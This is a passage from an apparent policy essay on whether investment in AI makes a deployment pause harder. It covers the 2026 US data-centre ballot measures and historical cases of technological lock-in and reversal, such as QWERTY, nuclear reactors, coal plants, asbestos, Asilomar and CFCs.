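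In the November 2026 elections, data centres lost 40 of 41 votes on local measures to restrict them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of ten states with such measures, while Ruddock counts thirteen. In Ohio, ten cities and villages voted on charter amendments backed by one campaign group, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

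Some of the strongest opposition came from states where companies are building most. Texas and Georgia elected governors who had called for a pause in data centre construction, as did Maine. In Georgia, Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996, after voters grew angry about power bills. Callander's argument about coverage would suggest that an industry is politically safest where it has invested most, but the places where data centres are built also bear the noise, construction traffic and strain on the power grid.

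Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide election, and voters were also worried about prices and corruption. The ballot measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centres. But they were held in towns where enough people cared to put the question on the ballot, so those towns are not a random sample of the country.

Investors' potential losses did not persuade Sanders to soften his position. When a podcast host told him that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession, Sanders replied that "maybe they should have thought about that before" investing so much, according to Tangermann's *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (2026). Furman's simulations suggest that the warning was exaggerated if it referred only to construction, but Sanders did not dispute it. He argued that companies had taken the risk knowingly.

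That answer rejects the political form of lock-in, in which an industry grows so large that governments feel obliged to protect it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies wanted to become "too big to fail" and were seeking public support that would tie taxpayers to their success. If more politicians answered as Sanders did, investors would have less reason to count on a rescue, but one senator's view will not change their expectations much.

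### Did the buildout create opponents as fast as defenders?

Between early 2025 and late 2026, the industry gained a campaign network with around $100 million, a union alliance and new lobbying groups. Its opponents went from scattered zoning disputes to a statewide moratorium, a bill in Congress and 40 ballot victories. Nobody has measured the two sides' strength on a common scale, but on construction the opponents seem to have gained strength at least as fast as the industry.

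Part of the explanation is that a data centre's neighbours are easy to organise. Each has a lot to lose, they live near one another, and they know which project to oppose. The benefits of AI are spread thinly over millions of users, few of whom would attend a council meeting to support a data centre in another state. Olson's theory predicts that small groups with large stakes will often beat large groups with small ones. In a town where a company wants to build, both the company and its neighbours can have this advantage.

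The type of decision also seems to matter. The industry and its allies did best when opposing state bills, helping to defeat some in Illinois and Pennsylvania. They did worst in referendums, where voters decide directly. Callander's advice to look at organised groups instead of polls therefore applies better to legislatures than to ballot measures.

Defenders and opponents may also emerge at different times. Neighbours often object as soon as a company announces a project, before anyone depends on it. Construction workers arrive next and leave when the building is finished. Customers come later and may stay for decades. If this pattern holds, 2026 could be close to the peak of opposition relative to support, and the balance would shift towards the industry as more people used what it had built. But opposition could keep growing if electricity bills continue to rise or AI eliminates many jobs.

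### Would opponents of data centres support a deployment pause?

Most voters give up very little by voting against a local data centre, because they can keep using the same chatbot, which will run in another town. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. Moving the building could satisfy a voter with any of these concerns. Under a deployment pause, however, people would have to give up a service they use, or wait longer for one that depends on it.

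Bernstein and Bloom think opposition to data centres is partly a proxy for a fight over AI itself, including job losses and the power of a few billionaires. They cite a Gallup finding that only 20% of Americans have confidence in major technology companies. If they are right, some opponents of data centres would also support limits on AI use. But their main figure, that more than two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities, doesn't separate dislike of AI from dislike of a large building nearby.

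A deployment pause would probably face broader opposition than a construction moratorium. The hypothetical insurer has no reason to defend a data centre in Ohio if it can rent computing elsewhere, but it would fight an order to switch off its claims system. Companies like it exist in every congressional district, so wider adoption would give the industry political support in more districts than building more data centres in Texas would.

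The AI industry's internal divisions would also help less in a general pause. Public First and Leading the Future spent millions fighting over how strictly to regulate AI, which is similar to Callander's second remedy. But the companies behind both networks earn money when people use AI, so they would share an interest in opposing a general halt. The US government managed to ban Anthropic's models from federal agencies, but Anthropic's competitors stood to gain the contracts. No competitor would benefit in that way from a pause that covered every supplier.

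Limits on data centre construction could still make a deployment pause easier later, even if the voters who supported them had no such aim. Scarcer computing makes AI more expensive, so fewer companies reorganise around it and fewer people come to depend on it. But scarcity also lets existing data centres charge more, which would leave their owners with more money to spend on resisting a pause.

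## Have past investments kept inferior or harmful technologies in use?

Companies have used AI widely for only a few years, too short a time to show whether investment makes it hard to give up. Older technologies have longer records. Economists call it lock-in when a technology stays in use because giving it up has become costly, even if people would now choose another. But a technology can also survive because nothing better is available, because its owners lobby well, or because nobody is sure it does harm. Only some of these explanations support the claim that investment makes AI deployment progressively harder to pause.

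### How an early lead can decide the winner

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who published it in 1989. An early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People choose in random order as their old equipment wears out, and each person keeps whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because manufacturers learn from experience.

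In a numerical example from Puffert's *Path Dependence*, people choose between technologies A and B. The first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who naturally prefer B benefit more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead can only grow.

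The process is easier to follow if each earlier adoption adds 1 instead of 0.1, so that a lead of three is enough. Suppose ten people adopt, five of whom prefer each technology:

| Preferences in order of arrival | After five people | What the other five choose | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, A, A, B, B, B, B, A | A leads 4 to 1 | All choose A | A wins 9 to 1 |
| B, A, B, B, B, A, A, A, A, B | B leads 4 to 1 | All choose B | B wins 9 to 1 |

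In the first row, the sixth person prefers B but gets 12 from A and only 11 from B. The two groups have the same tastes and differ only in who came first. With the original numbers, it takes an average of 441 adoptions for one technology to get 21 ahead, and each is equally likely to win.

In this model, leaving the winning technology becomes progressively harder as its lead grows. When A is 21 adopters ahead, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. When A is 100 adopters ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 8, or 12 for someone who prefers A. A government that waits therefore has to pay more, and a subsidy that is too small changes no one's choice.

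Sunk capital plays no part in this, however, because everyone chooses only when their old equipment has worn out, and A's lead matters because adoption has made A better. The model also has no option of using neither technology, so it describes competition between two AI suppliers, or two ways of building AI, better than a pause. It is still relevant to a pause because AI may keep improving through use while the fallback does not, so that each year of use widens the gap between them even if nobody has sunk any money.

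### The QWERTY keyboard

Arthur's best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. Its fullest early account is *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) by Paul David, the historian who compared the computer with the dynamo. David traced the layout to an early typewriter whose metal bars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Its inventor rearranged the letters until the bars jammed less. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873.

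At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no type bars to jam and put ten of the most useful letters in one row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and was designed for the QWERTY layout from the beginning. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout they expected to find at work.

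The typists' skill was the complementary investment that mattered. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because changing a machine's layout was cheap and relearning the keys was hard. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the new skill to another company. An employer that wants its staff to stay able to work without AI faces the same problem.

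David thought standardizing on QWERTY was a costly mistake. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no good evidence that QWERTY is worse. According to Puffert, they showed that David's figures came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%.

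The difference determines whether staying with QWERTY is a mistake. If the advantage is 4% and retraining takes a month of work time, a typist needs about two years to make up the loss, and many would have changed jobs by then. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and argues that the layout and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

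There is less agreement about how QWERTY won than about whether it is inferior. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught typing. They suggested that rival keyboard makers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did while QWERTY was taking over.

QWERTY is nonetheless an unusually clear case. A substitute existed, uncertainty about harm played no part, and David rejected the theory that manufacturers had conspired to protect the layout. The remaining explanation is that typing skills are expensive to replace, and they have preserved a choice from the 1870s through several generations of machines. But the case supports only a modest claim about AI, because users may have lost very little by keeping the layout.

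### When is lock-in a mistake?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three situations that people often confuse. First, history may shape a choice without making it worse, as when a factory keeps an old machine because replacing it would cost more than running it. Second, a choice may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen and be too expensive to reverse, which is regrettable but not inefficient given what people knew. Third, a bad choice may be remediable, meaning that a feasible alternative was known to leave people better off overall, but it still wasn't taken.

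Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt the third, because a mistake that can be fixed is also an opportunity for profit. In Arthur's second example, all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 0.1 more with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A, although the first hundred adopters would together get 1,885 from B and only 1,495 from A. But a company that owned B could pay the first adopter 6 to choose it, the next 5.7, and so on. After 20 payments totaling 63, B would match A without a subsidy, and the company could recover its money from later customers.

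This remedy requires someone who owns B and knows what it will be worth. Puffert replies that such foresight is usually missing in the cases people study, which is why early choices matter so much.

For AI, the distinction corresponds to two of the ways a pause can become harder. If companies have built so much that a pause would cost more than the harm it prevented, continuing is regrettable but correct, and K has passed the threshold K*. If a pause would still be worth its cost but its opponents can block it, the failure is remediable in principle. Evidence that a technology is hard to abandon does not by itself show which of these has happened.

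The market remedy works poorly for a pause. Nobody owns a pause, so no company can subsidise it now and charge for its benefits later. Much of the harm may also fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers of AI, so their losses do not create an opportunity for profit. Liebowitz and Margolis were writing about competition between products, and their doubts apply less to harms of this kind.

### Light-water reactors

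Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen, or combine gas cooling with graphite. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water is inferior to some of these alternatives and became dominant largely because the US Navy chose it for submarines.

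The Navy's orders gave two American companies, Westinghouse and General Electric, experience that nobody else had. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. The first large American civilian nuclear station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of a naval project. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of nuclear development, wanted more research before building it, but others in government overruled the commission.

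The U.S. government supported nuclear power heavily. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Atomic Energy Commission's research at about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors received around 40% of the commission's research budget. A law limiting the industry's liability for accidents may have been worth at least as much by 2005 as all the commission's civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though that estimate is highly uncertain. According to Cowan, American subsidies abroad went only to reactor types that had been tested in the United States.

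Manufacturers then sold reactors in the expectation that experience would lower costs. Westinghouse and General Electric offered stations at a fixed price and bore any extra costs themselves. In 1963, General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek station at 60% below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. In 1968, the average reactor ordered was to have a capacity of 926 megawatts, but the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had only 200.

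Builders did learn something from the early plants. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second reduced it by another 4%. Cowan's earlier thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987), used simulations to study how such learning affects competition between technologies. In the simulations, stronger learning made the market settle on one technology sooner and made it more likely to settle on an inferior one.

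The claim that a better reactor design lost is hard to establish. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the largest net benefits if it had been the survivor, and nobody can observe what those benefits would have been. The operating records he uses favour heavy water, but they don't allow for differences in regulation between countries. When he compares countries' averages instead of individual reactors, light water looks much better, though still not as good as heavy water.

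People at the time could not tell which reactor design was best either. A 1954 summary of cost studies put electricity from one light-water design at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, from a fast breeder reactor at 0.65 cents, and from a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 1.03 cents. Its author warned that even the largest of these differences might be within the margin of error. In a debate published in 1957, two experts defended reactors that run on natural uranium and two defended reactors that run on enriched uranium, which light-water reactors need. A Canadian official on the first side and a Westinghouse representative on the second each defended his own employer's approach.

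Current evidence does not show that the reactor designs that lost out were better. *Can They Compete?* (2024) finds that most of the reactor types under discussion are either unavailable or more expensive than other low-carbon technologies. But Arthur's model would also predict this for designs that missed decades of development, so the finding cannot show how good they might have become.

If the choice was a mistake, it was probably regrettable rather than remediable, given what was known in the 1950s. But a government could have learned more by building several designs before favouring one. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that a planner could in principle do this, and here the government was already paying for much of the work. Their scepticism about lock-in also mainly concerns private markets, and a navy's choice of engine is very different from a choice made in a private market. Margolis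 and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about other settings.

Sunk capital explains little of why light water reactors came to dominate. When they pulled ahead, only a few civilian reactors existed, and utilities could have ordered another design without closing any of them. Light water led because engineers knew more about it, governments supported it, and no alternative was as well developed. The closest parallel in AI is an early military or government contract that gives one way of building models a lead over safer ones. That lead could continue after all the original chips and models are retired, because engineers apply what they learned to the next generation. Knowledge may spread faster between AI companies than it did between reactor makers, which would make one company's lead less durable but could entrench a method they all share.

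We can learn much less about a pause from the reactor case, because being locked into one type of reactor didn't commit a country to nuclear power. Several countries later gave it up.

### Coal plants and carbon lock-in

Fossil fuels are a stronger example, because their harm is large and well established and the equipment lasts for decades. Gregory Unruh, a scholar of business and the environment, introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) summarises the idea as a combination of infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investment that resists change.

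A hypothetical coal plant shows the effect of sunk investment alone. Suppose the plant costs $35 to run for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and building it adds another $30. A new low-carbon source costs $50, including construction. Nobody would build the coal plant at $65, but the owner of an existing one would keep running it, because $35 is less than $50. Closing the existing plant would take a carbon charge of more than $15 per megawatt-hour, while no charge is needed to deter construction of a new one.

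Puffert calls keeping old equipment in use the most trivial form of dependence on the past, because it ends when the equipment wears out. But a coal plant can last 40 years or more, and its owner can extend that with repairs.

Climate scientists have estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings will emit if people use them for as long as usual. In 2010, Davis, Caldeira and Matthews estimated 496 billion tonnes. In 2019, Tong and colleagues estimated 658 billion, about a third more. Both estimates have wide ranges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a decade of construction made the climate problem considerably harder to solve.

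In its most recent full assessment, from 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life, and that planned projects would raise the total to 850 billion. Scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C allowed around 510 billion tonnes in total from 2020. Meeting that target would therefore require retiring some equipment early, using it less or capturing its emissions. In late 2025, the Global Carbon Project estimated that only about 170 billion tonnes remained for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

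These figures apply if owners behave as they have in the past, but that behaviour can change. Nearly a third of American coal capacity closed during the 2010s, largely because gas had become cheap and many plants were old. Similarly, the plant in the example would close without any carbon charge if a substitute cost less than $35.

In *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the United States* (2021), Rebecca Davis, Holladay and Sims estimate that a carbon tax of $51 a tonne would bring the average retirement forward by only about two years, while a subsidy of $20 per megawatt-hour would delay it by six. The tax has a small effect partly because, in their model, most of the plants would close soon anyway. A tax would probably matter more in Asia, where many coal plants are young.

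Ownership and regulation also affect whether past spending keeps a plant open. In many American states, regulators let electricity companies earn a set return on the money they have invested, provided the plant remains useful. A company that closes a coal plant early may lose that return. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant estimated in *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets* that companies under this system retire only 45% as much coal capacity as a cost-minimising company would. The rules give companies a reason to keep plants open because of past spending that a sensible owner would otherwise ignore.

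Politics can keep a plant open even when its owner wants to close it. In May 2025, about a week before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Department of Energy ordered it to keep running, citing a risk of power shortages. The owner's sunk investment cannot explain the order, since the owner had already decided to shut the plant.

In 2020, Germany held its first auction to pay owners of hard-coal plants to close them. Owners named the compensation they would accept, and the government took the lowest bids. It retired about 4.8 gigawatts at an average of roughly €66,000 per megawatt. One of the winning plants was Moorburg in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015 and cost around €3 billion to build. The government had capped bids at €165,000 per megawatt, so Moorburg's owner could have received at most about €264 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost.

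The owner accepted so little because the quasi-rent it could still expect from the plant had collapsed. But governments can easily overpay. When Germany promised €4.35 billion to the owners of lignite plants, the European Commission questioned whether those plants would have stayed profitable for as long as Germany had assumed in calculating the payments.

Uncertainty about harm may explain why people built so many fossil-fuel plants before the 1990s, but it cannot explain why fossil-fuel emissions have grown by more than 60% since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. For much of that time, low-carbon electricity cost more than fossil-fuel electricity, the industry lobbied against limits, and each country hoped that others would act first. The effects of these causes are hard to separate from those of sunk capital over the whole period, because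 the owners who lobby also have plants to protect.

Coal supports the claim that building assets makes it costlier to stop using them when they last for decades and have no other use. AI chips differ from coal plants in that they seem to last five or six years instead of 40 and mostly belong to companies with no guaranteed return. If companies stopped buying chips, most of this added cost would disappear within a decade, whereas a coal plant finished this year could still be running in the 2060s.

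The power plants that serve data centres are closer to the coal case. Gui and Dai describe utilities that meet sudden demand from data centres by running coal and gas plants harder, postponing closures or building new gas plants. Some of these utilities earn a regulated return, so they would have reason to keep the plants open even after the chips were gone. This would prolong dependence on fossil fuels more than on AI, since a gas plant can supply other customers during a pause.

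### Asbestos in chlorine plants

The United States still allows some chlorine plants to use asbestos, which causes cancer when people inhale its fibres. The plants make chlorine by passing electricity through salt water, and an asbestos sheet called a diaphragm keeps the products apart. Some of the chlorine is used to treat drinking water.

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later, a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges ruled that the agency had not shown that its ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk, and had not properly examined the dangers of the substitutes. They also objected that banning three types of product would cost $200 to $300 million to save about seven lives.

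The chlorine industry's sunk capital does not explain why the EPA lost, because the ban had exempted chlorine diaphragms from the start. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos was dangerous. The court decided the case on what the law required the EPA to prove. The agency did not attempt another broad ban until Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016.

The rule covering the chlorine plants did not come until March 2024, when eight of them, owned by three companies, still used asbestos. A good substitute had existed for decades. Most new chlorine plants elsewhere use a synthetic membrane, which needs less electricity. But replacing asbestos diaphragms with membranes typically requires new cells and equipment to purify the salt water.

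The 2024 rule banned imports of asbestos for diaphragms almost immediately but gave existing plants time to convert. Most plants must stop using asbestos by May 2029. A company converting several plants to membranes must convert the first by that date, the second by 2032 and the third by 2036. The EPA had proposed giving every plant two years. Industry groups objected that rapid conversion would interrupt the supply of chlorine, including for water treatment. The longer deadlines may reflect real limits on how fast companies can rebuild plants, successful lobbying, or both.

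Companies and trade groups challenged the rule in the same appeals court that had struck down the 1989 ban. In June 2025, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a month later. The deadlines stayed in place, and the lawsuit remained unresolved.

Sunk capital seems to have affected when these plants must stop using asbestos more than whether they must. It had this effect because short-lived parts had to fit longer-lived ones. Operators replace the asbestos diaphragms every few years, so a ban on new ones would have quickly removed asbestos from the plants if anything else had fitted the cells. Railways show the same pattern over a longer period. Puffert points out that none of the original early nineteenth-century track or rolling stock is still in use, but the width between the rails has survived because each new piece had to fit the pieces around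 it.

AI also combines short-lived parts with longer-lived ones. A chip lasts a few years, but its replacement goes into the same building, and a new model goes into procedures that a company designed for the old one. The system can therefore outlast its parts for as long as companies keep replacing them. But the EPA could set deadlines plant by plant because it was dealing with three companies, whereas a deployment pause would affect many thousands of organisations that have built AI into their work.

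The chlorine companies also have more reason to convert than companies facing an AI pause would. They are giving up asbestos permanently, and lower electricity bills will offset some of the cost of a new membrane plant. A company that expects to switch its AI back on after twelve months has little reason to spend years building a replacement, however much notice it gets.

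## How have societies stopped technologies after the money was spent?

Voters and governments have stopped some technologies after companies had paid for the plants and equipment. Austria built a nuclear power station but never started it, Japan shut down all its reactors, and nearly every country gave up leaded petrol and CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1974, by contrast, biologists paused some of their own experiments before anyone had invested much in them.

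### A pause before the money arrived

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria from the human gut might come to carry genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach genes from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. Other work could continue, though the committee urged researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria.

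The moratorium lasted about seven months. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, called it "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it. It was voluntary, but American researchers had a practical reason to follow official advice. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most projects of this kind and could withdraw its support.

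When Berg's committee called for the moratorium, it also asked for an international meeting in early 1975, so scientists knew when the pause would be reconsidered. About 150 people met that February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the mood changed there. By the second day James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, wanted to end it. Sydney Brenner promoted the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that work could resume more safely. On the third evening, lawyers warned about lawsuits and government regulation, which made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

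Restrictions then replaced the pause. An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, and the NIH issued formal guidelines in July 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments required laboratories with airlocks and protective clothing. According to Fredrickson, the restrictions did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978. The feared epidemics did not occur, and Berg wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident.

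Commercial interest was small but already present. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Both inventors named in the application had signed the call for restraint. According to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, company representatives attended the conference. One of the inventors co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to commercialise the technique, and by the middle of that year the company had $100,000 of venture capital.

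Compliance became less reliable once researchers were racing to make insulin. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat insulin genes using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the results after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. Yi quotes an observer in a laboratory there who found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech instead built artificial genes, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

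One breach at a university does not prove that money weakened the rules. But Berg also doubted that the Asilomar approach would work where economic self-interest was at stake, and thought it had succeeded because scientists settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. The moratorium was much less disruptive than a deployment pause would be, because it interrupted only two types of experiment and nobody outside the laboratory was using the results.

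### A finished power station that never opened

Austria began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, in 1972, after parliament had unanimously supported the project. In 1976, the government started a campaign to inform citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, which set off a public debate. Large demonstrations followed. After further protests, including a hunger strike outside parliament, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed to a referendum, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*.

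By then the owners, a group of Austrian electricity companies, had completed the plant. Meadows (1987) put its cost at 8 billion schillings, or about a billion dollars at the time of writing. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of voters rejected nuclear power, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power generation the following month.

The experiments on sunk costs suggested that people find it especially hard to abandon a nearly complete project. Zwentendorf was complete, and a majority still voted to abandon it. The vote was close, so the bias may have affected many voters, but it was not strong enough to decide the outcome.

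The owners took much longer to give up, keeping the plant in working order with 200 staff until 1985 in the hope that parliament would reverse the ban. Zwentendorf's own history, *after the referendum*, gives a total cost of 14 billion schillings, including maintenance and liquidation. If that figure and Meadows' are comparable, keeping the plant ready and winding it up cost three-quarters as much as building it. The owners were in effect paying for the option to start the plant later, which they never used.

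They also demanded compensation, and in March 1984 a regional court ruled that the Austrian state owed them a fair amount for the ban, according to the legal database Jusline. The state appealed, and in October 1985 the Supreme Court asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban's main provision. But the ban outlasted the dispute. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended serious attempts to reverse it, and in 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep the country free of nuclear power.

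Some of the investment kept its value. The owners sold the fuel rods and other parts, and the trained staff found jobs elsewhere in the energy industry, some at German nuclear plants. A coal-fired power station opened nearby in 1987, on a site chosen to use the existing power lines. In the pause-cost formula, s was well above zero for the lines and staff and close to zero for the reactor building. The coal station also shows that a substitute can cause its own harms.

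When the vote went against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria lost the money it had spent building the plant and the cheaper electricity it might have had. But nobody depended on the plant, because no household or factory had ever used its electricity, so nobody had to find another supply.

### Japan's reactors

Japan depended on nuclear reactors for about 30% of its electricity before March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. At the time, 37 of the country's 54 reactors were running, and within 14 months none were.

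Reactors stopped for mandatory safety inspections and upgrades, as the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) notes, and could not restart without approval. A government only had to withhold that approval to keep a reactor off, so the halt did not require a single dramatic decision.

Electricity companies replaced the lost power by restarting old coal, gas and oil plants and importing more fuel. Fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) cites a government estimate that the replacement fuel cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year between 2011 and 2014, or 0.65% of GDP. The estimate excludes what the companies had paid to build the reactors. The old plants made the pause possible, but they cost more to run than the reactors, which made it expensive.

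Customers paid much of the cost. Each region had one electricity company, which could raise household prices with the government's permission when its costs rose. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, 33% in Hokkaido and 29% in Kansai, all of which had relied heavily on nuclear power. In Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, they rose by 14%.

Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how the higher prices affected health. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. In the 21 largest cities, households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter, and very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of the population, so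 the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

The shutdown probably did not cause all of these deaths, because oil was also expensive in those years. Okinawa's 14% rise gives a rough idea of how much prices might have increased anyway. But the estimate leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

The 2019 paper went further and concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. It attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation. But the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with those it may have prevented in future accidents, because closing other reactors could not undo the one that had already happened. Nobody knows how many deaths, if any, it prevented. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold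 weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

Restarting Japan's reactors has taken far longer than shutting them down. The first reactor to restart under new safety standards did so in August 2015. By April 2026, the fleet had shrunk from 54 reactors to 33. Fifteen had restarted, with 14.6 of the fleet's 33.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to the industry association JAIF. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* lists ten more in the approval process.

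TEPCO, the Tokyo utility that owned the Fukushima plant, restarted its first reactor only in January 2026, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Before the restart, the national government promised to pay for evacuation routes, and TEPCO promised the region 100 billion yen. The company has postponed restarting a second reactor there until 2029 or 2030. Restarting reactors saves fuel. Analysts expected Japan's imports of liquefied natural gas to fall by 4 million tonnes in 2026, to 62 million, partly because more nuclear power was available, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan's TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster* (2026).

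A pause that is easy to begin can therefore be slow to end, particularly when each restart needs separate approval and the rules have changed in the meantime. Before their moratorium began, the biologists at Asilomar avoided this problem by arranging a meeting to review it, whereas Japan had no date set for a review.

The possibility of a long delay gives AI companies a reason to oppose even a short pause. A reactor can sit idle for more than 13 years and still have useful life left, and one Japanese reactor reached its fiftieth year in November 2025. An AI chip would be worthless after 13 years idle. If companies fear that a twelve-month deployment pause could last as long as Japan's reactor shutdowns, they will oppose it as strongly as they would a permanent ban.

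### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and helped make foam. They also rose into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. People who used CFCs could not see the damage, but in the 1980s scientists discovered a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. At first the treaty required only a 50% cut in CFC production and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021). In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of both. They later set the deadline for CFCs at 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

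The Montreal Protocol mainly limited the supply of newly made chemicals such as CFCs instead of banning the equipment that used them (ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, *Montreal Protocol*). Suppose a country has 15 million refrigerators that each last 15 years. A ban on using them would force households to replace all 15 million at once. If the country only banned making new ones with CFCs, households could replace about a million a year, as they would have anyway, provided there was still enough refrigerant to repair the rest.

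Governments also made allowances for repairs. Many companies first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less but must still be phased out eventually. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* lists an allowance of up to 0.5% of the original level until 2030 for servicing existing equipment, as well as exemptions for a few essential uses in health care and laboratories.

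Poorer countries objected that the treaty would deny them the cheap refrigeration that rich countries had while they were developing, according to EBSCO. Rich countries responded by setting up a fund to pay for conversions, and it began work in January 1991. By the end of 2019 it had provided $3.73 billion to 148 countries, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports. That is less than a tenth of what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates a single one-gigawatt AI campus costs.

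*Success in the making* (2012), from the United Nations Environment Programme, reports that by 2011 countries had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, and that most had met their targets well ahead of schedule.

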